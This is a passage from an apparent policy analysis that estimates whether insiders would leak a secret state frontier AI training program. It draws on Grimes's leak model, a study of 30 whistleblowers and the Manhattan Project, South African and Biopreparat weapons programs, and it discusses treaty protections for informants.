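Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, estimated p from three American scandals to test whether huge alleged conspiracies, such as a faked Moon landing, could have stayed secret. He assumed that the people involved generally try to keep the secret, that leaks occur independently, and that a single leak, deliberate or accidental, exposes everything. He calculated p for each scandal by assuming that the chance of exposure had reached at least one half by the time the story came out.

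| Scandal | People counted | Years until exposure | p (percent a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet surveillance by the National Security Agency (NSA) | 30,000 | 6 | 0.0004 |
| Tuskegee study, which withheld penicillin from Black men with syphilis | 6,700 | 25 | 0.0004 |
| Misleading forensic evidence from the FBI | 500 | 6 | 0.025 |

Grimes used a slightly different formula from the one above:

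1 − exp(−t × (1 − (1 − p)ᴺ))

The two agree closely when N × p is small. But Grimes uses the chance that somebody talks within a year as the yearly rate of exposure, and that chance can't exceed one. His formula therefore never gives more than a 95 percent chance of exposure over three years, however many people know.

With Grimes's lowest value of p, a conspiracy could keep its risk of exposure under 5 percent for five years if it had at most about 2,500 people, or for ten years if it had at most 1,257. *Correction* (Grimes, 2016) later fixed the equations for groups that change in size, which had wrongly allowed the total chance of exposure to fall as conspirators died. The results for groups of constant size did not change.

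The main published criticism is about the data. In *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, Hagen (2022) points out that Grimes used only three cases, all of which were exposed. Nobody can count the conspiracies that stayed secret, so his p may be too high. But Grimes also counted the entire staff of the NSA, most of whom probably knew nothing about the program, and this makes p too low. He acknowledged both problems and deliberately chose large headcounts to give the conspirators a best case.

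Hagen also reports an objection from the philosopher M. Dentith, who argues that none of the three people who exposed these scandals was a conspirator. Frederic Whitehurst, for example, took no part in the FBI misconduct he reported. Hagen replies that all three were nevertheless insiders at the institutions concerned. For a verifier, this means that colleagues in nearby offices who were never part of a secret program might also report it.

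The result depends heavily on the headcount. Grimes mentions that 28 agents did the hair analysis at the centre of the FBI scandal, and using 28 instead of his 500 raises p to about 0.44 percent. The next table applies three values of p to the witting groups estimated earlier, again over three years.

| Basis for p | Chance of disclosure, 49 people (percent) | Chance of disclosure, 223 people (percent) |
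|---|---|---|
| NSA, all 30,000 staff | 0.06 | 0.3 |
| FBI, 500 forensic staff | 3.5 | 15 |
| FBI, 28 hair analysts | 48 | 95 |

With Grimes's own values, either program would probably go three years without a disclosure, but with the smaller FBI headcount, the frontier program almost certainly would not. These estimates vary too widely for a government to rely on them when deciding whether to sign an agreement.

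Hagen, drawing on the philosopher David Coady, also argues that a conspiracy can succeed even if it is eventually exposed. A state that needs perhaps a year or two to prepare and a hundred days to train a model may not care much whether the secret lasts ten years.

### Why insiders do not act independently

In a vetted and closely watched team, earlier events would change the chance of a leak. If security officers catch one person leaking, the others learn what happens to people who talk. If someone escapes and gets asylum, others may follow. An alarming test result could make a dozen people willing to talk in the same week. Grimes's model leaves out these effects. When he restated it in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (2021), he called the process "memoryless", meaning that earlier events don't change the chance of a leak.

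Vetting also selects people who are alike. Suppose there is an even chance that the state has chosen people who will never talk, and an even chance that each person has a 0.2 percent chance of talking each year. The average is 0.1 percent, as in the right-hand column of the first table, but with 500 people over three years, the chance of disclosure is 48 percent instead of 78 percent. With 5,000 people it is only 50 percent, because adding people makes no difference if the whole group is loyal.

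The chance that someone talks also depends on what they would gain or lose by it. *Suspicious conspiracy theories* discusses what the philosopher Charles Pigden calls "defectibility". A conspiracy is defectible if its members would lose little and gain a lot by leaving. A government can deter them with prison sentences and make leaving less appealing with good pay and housing. It can also choose people who keep secrets professionally. Hagen cites Fletcher Prouty, a former liaison between the American military and the CIA, who suggested that such people exist. They may keep secrets much better than the scientists and officials in Grimes's cases did.

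### What happened to 30 whistleblowers

Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, studied people who did come forward. They drew 30 cases at random from lists of well-known whistleblowers on Wikipedia and at the Government Accountability Project, an American organisation that works with whistleblowers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries. Beri and Baker recorded 58 details of each case, using interviews, news reports and academic work. Where the evidence was unclear, they gave a range, counting the unclear cases first as "no" and then as "yes".

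Only four of the 30 whistleblowers, or 13 percent, sought anonymity. All four got it at first, but two, Chelsea Manning and Reality Winner, later lost it. Beri and Baker think the share is low partly because anonymous cases are less likely to become famous, and partly because people under great stress make poor decisions. Between 57 and 67 percent of the 30 suffered retaliation. Employers unfairly dismissed 20 to 30 percent, and 13 to 23 percent received death threats. At least 87 percent seemed to have acted partly for moral reasons, and at least a third had a grudge.

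At least two-thirds of the whistleblowers made their first report within a year of discovering the wrongdoing, but a report within that time could still come too late to stop a hundred-day training run. Half of the first reports went to someone inside the organisation. In a secret state program, an engineer who went to a manager first might alert the security staff before any verifier heard about the concern.

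The study can't be used to estimate p, because it includes only people whose reports succeeded and doesn't count those who knew and said nothing. Its cases partly resemble a secret state program, since government bodies were responsible in 43 percent of them and a fifth involved intelligence, including three at the NSA. But nearly three-quarters took place in the United States, where a whistleblower can usually find a lawyer and a newspaper. The most common kinds of wrongdoing were fraud and safety violations, and reporting those seldom carries the penalties for revealing a state secret. The study is therefore better evidence of what deters people than of how many would come forward in a repressive state.

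### Three secret weapons programs

Past weapons programs are a closer comparison. The staff totals for South Africa and Biopreparat are rough figures from later accounts, and there is no reliable figure for the share of staff who knew what they were working on in any of the three programs.

| Program | Staff | Witting share | Time kept secret | How it came out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | 125,310 at its peak | Perhaps 1 or 2 percent | About 3 years | The government announced it |
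| South African nuclear weapons | Around 300 at the end | Unknown | About 15 years | The government announced it |
| Soviet Biopreparat | Around 30,000 | Unknown | About 15 years | A director defected |

The Manhattan Project built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. In *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, Wellerstein (2013) estimates that about 485,000 people had worked on the bomb by August 1945. Because so many workers left, this total was nearly four times the peak workforce, a figure he took from an official report on contractors' employees. In construction at the Hanford site, turnover averaged 20 percent a month.

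Most Manhattan Project workers didn't know what they were building. According to the Nuclear Museum, workers' badges showed their clearance level. Leading scientists generally knew that the goal was a bomb, while construction workers learned only what their jobs required. The witting share in the table, meaning the share who knew the purpose, is a guess based on employment at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, which Wellerstein puts at a couple of thousand at most. The guess is imprecise because some people at Los Alamos did not know the purpose and some people elsewhere did.

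The atomic bomb program was officially secret until President Truman announced the bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August 1945, according to the history *The Manhattan Project*. But the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"* describes a declassified official history that records more than 1,500 leak investigations and about 100 suspected cases of espionage. Most of the leaks seem to have been accidental. In 1943, several clergymen in the American South preached about the energy in uranium-235, and investigators traced the sermons to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college.

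If the project averaged 100,000 workers over its last two wartime years, there was roughly one leak case for every 130 worker-years. That is about 0.75 percent per worker per year, 30 times Grimes's highest value of p, yet the public didn't find out. Grimes's assumption that one leak exposes everything was clearly wrong here. Most leaks reached people who didn't understand them or had no reason to act.

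Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who came to Los Alamos with the British team, passed details of the bomb to the Soviet Union. Under an AI agreement, a state in the Soviet position would be one of the verifiers, so keeping the program out of the newspapers would not help a violator much. According to the official history, the Manhattan Project's security was due largely to patriotism and loyalty to soldiers at the front. A peacetime program that broke a treaty might not inspire the same loyalty, unless its staff believed that a rival was cheating too.

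By 1978, South Africa had decided to build a nuclear deterrent, and it went on to complete six weapons. President F. W. de Klerk revealed them in 1993, after the government had dismantled them. Other countries had suspected the program since at least 1977, when the Soviet Union spotted a test site in the Kalahari Desert, but no insider gave the public proof. South Africa did not join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty until 1991, so during most of the program its staff had no treaty violation to report. The case still shows that a program with a few hundred people can continue for longer than any plausible training run without an insider publicly exposing it.

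Biopreparat is the closest comparison because it hid a treaty violation. The Soviet Union set it up in the early 1970s as a civilian pharmaceutical organisation and used it to develop biological weapons, which the Biological Weapons Convention banned from 1975. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989 while on a trip to France. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, moved to the United States in 1992 and described the program in more detail.

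Even if only 1,000 people understood what Biopreparat was for, one defection in the 14 years after the ban took effect is a rate of about 0.007 percent per person per year. At that rate, the frontier AI program would have about a 5 percent chance of disclosure in three years. The rate is very rough because it is based on one case, and there may have been other, unidentified informants. Still, the record gives little reason to rely on insiders in a closed country without any scheme to help them.

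### How an agreement could protect insiders

Baker and colleagues want verifiers to meet employees in person, because ordinary secure messaging may not protect people whose offices have cameras and whose computers the state has tampered with. A state would regularly send relevant staff to a building the verifiers guard. Everyone would stay for the same length of time, so that security officers couldn't tell who had talked.

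During a visit, an employee could use a closely supervised computer to read the laboratory's declarations about their own work and report anything false. For example, an engineer might know that a job used 4,000 chips when the laboratory declared only 1,000. Like interviews, this method could draw on unwitting staff.

These visits would cover only people the state admits to employing. Baker and colleagues suggest checking the list against publications, social media and the usual number of staff for the work. If the state left people out or sent impostors, anyone in the group could report that too. The state would send nobody from a hidden laboratory, so verifiers would have to rely on tracking known specialists.

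Verifiers could also pay informants. The American financial regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalty that results from their information, and Beri and Baker favour a similar scheme for AI. This works when a company has to pay a fine, but a state might refuse to pay, so the other parties to an agreement would probably have to fund the rewards. Beri and Baker also recommend witness protection and suggest American visas for informants from abroad.

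*Article X* of a draft treaty on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by two of MIRI's leaders, goes further. It would protect employees, contractors, officials, suppliers and researchers, as well as relatives and close associates who are at risk. It would cancel any confidentiality agreement that stops someone from reporting a violation, require countries to offer whistleblowers and their families asylum, travel documents and safe transit, and make retaliation itself a violation of the treaty.

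Under the draft, a credible report could lead to an inspection if a majority of the treaty's executive council approved. The country would have to open the site within 24 hours, and inspectors could search people and vehicles leaving in the meantime. The normal limit is 20 such inspections per country each year, so verifiers would need to sort good reports from bad ones. Beri and Baker cite figures showing that the SEC received nearly 25,000 tips in its 2024 fiscal year and gave awards to 47 people.

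A state willing to break the main agreement might also break its promises to whistleblowers. It could take away passports, keep relatives at home when a scientist travels, and punish them if the scientist doesn't return. The treaty's offer of asylum would then help only people who could get their families out. The AI Whistleblower Initiative's *INSIDE AI #16* (2025) summarises a report on AI verification, which finds that whistleblower programs could be reliable in principle, but that a state's power to intimidate people or secure their loyalty limits the programs' use in national security. Baker and colleagues also concede that a sufficiently loyal and compartmentalised staff might all lie.

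Protection could still help, because intimidation is difficult to hide completely. Foreign colleagues would notice if a country stopped its AI researchers from travelling, and refusing to send staff to the scheduled meetings would be an open violation that the other parties could respond to. But the measures are likely to be weakest in countries that already restrict travel and watch their scientists, which is where verifiers need them most.

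Some evidence suggests that employees in China will disclose how a model was made. In 2025 an anonymous writer who claimed to work for Huawei published an account on the code-sharing website GitHub. According to the AI Whistleblower Initiative, the writer alleged that one team had copied the trained parameters of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, and later DeepSeek-V3, and presented the results as Huawei's own Pangu models. The writer also claimed that another team had struggled to train models from scratch on Huawei's chips and had faced stricter rules.

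The allegations remain unverified, as does the writer's identity. A group called HonestAGI had found the parameters of a Pangu model and a Qwen model unusually similar, with a correlation of 0.927 compared with 0.7 or less for most comparable pairs. Huawei acknowledged only that it had drawn on open-source code. Outsiders could test part of the story because Huawei had released the model, which a secret program would not do. Accusing a company of copying, as the writer did, is also probably far less dangerous than revealing a government's secret.

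### Why foreign contractors and former staff may matter more

The simple formula gives everyone the same p, but a few people who can talk safely may be more likely to expose a program than hundreds who can't. If ten foreign contractors know about a program and each has a 5 percent chance a year of reporting it, the chance of a disclosure within three years is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79 percent. For the 223 witting participants in the frontier program, at 0.1 percent a year each, the chance over the same period is only 49 percent. The 5 percent figure is invented, but it is reasonable to expect a much higher p for people whose homes and families are outside the state's control.

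Contractors are also harder to vet and supervise than permanent staff. Edward Snowden, who exposed the NSA's surveillance, was a contractor. A foreign contractor may have a legal duty to its own government. If the UAE's first Falcon model had been a secret program, French investigators could have questioned employees of LightOn, a French contractor on the project, without the UAE's permission.

Former staff may be easier to reach than current staff, particularly if they move abroad. If a fifth of the witting staff leave each year, as assumed earlier, then by the end of the third year people in the smaller program will have known the secret for a combined 147 person-years while employed and about 44 after leaving. If everyone's p is 0.1 percent while employed, the chance of disclosure by current staff is 14 percent. If p rises to 1 percent after people leave, the chance of disclosure by either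 group is 45 percent.

The evidence that people talk more freely after leaving is weak. Beri and Baker found that at least 77 percent of the whistleblowers they studied reported while still employed. The cases may come from places where employees can contact a journalist or regulator without the state finding out, and famous cases may over-represent people who still had access to documents. Pasechnik was still running his institute when he defected and Alibek had already left his post, but both got out of the country.

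A careful state would therefore hire only its own citizens, keep them for as long as possible and restrict their travel afterwards. These precautions would make recruitment harder, because the state would lose access to foreign specialists and some of its own engineers might refuse a job they could never safely leave.
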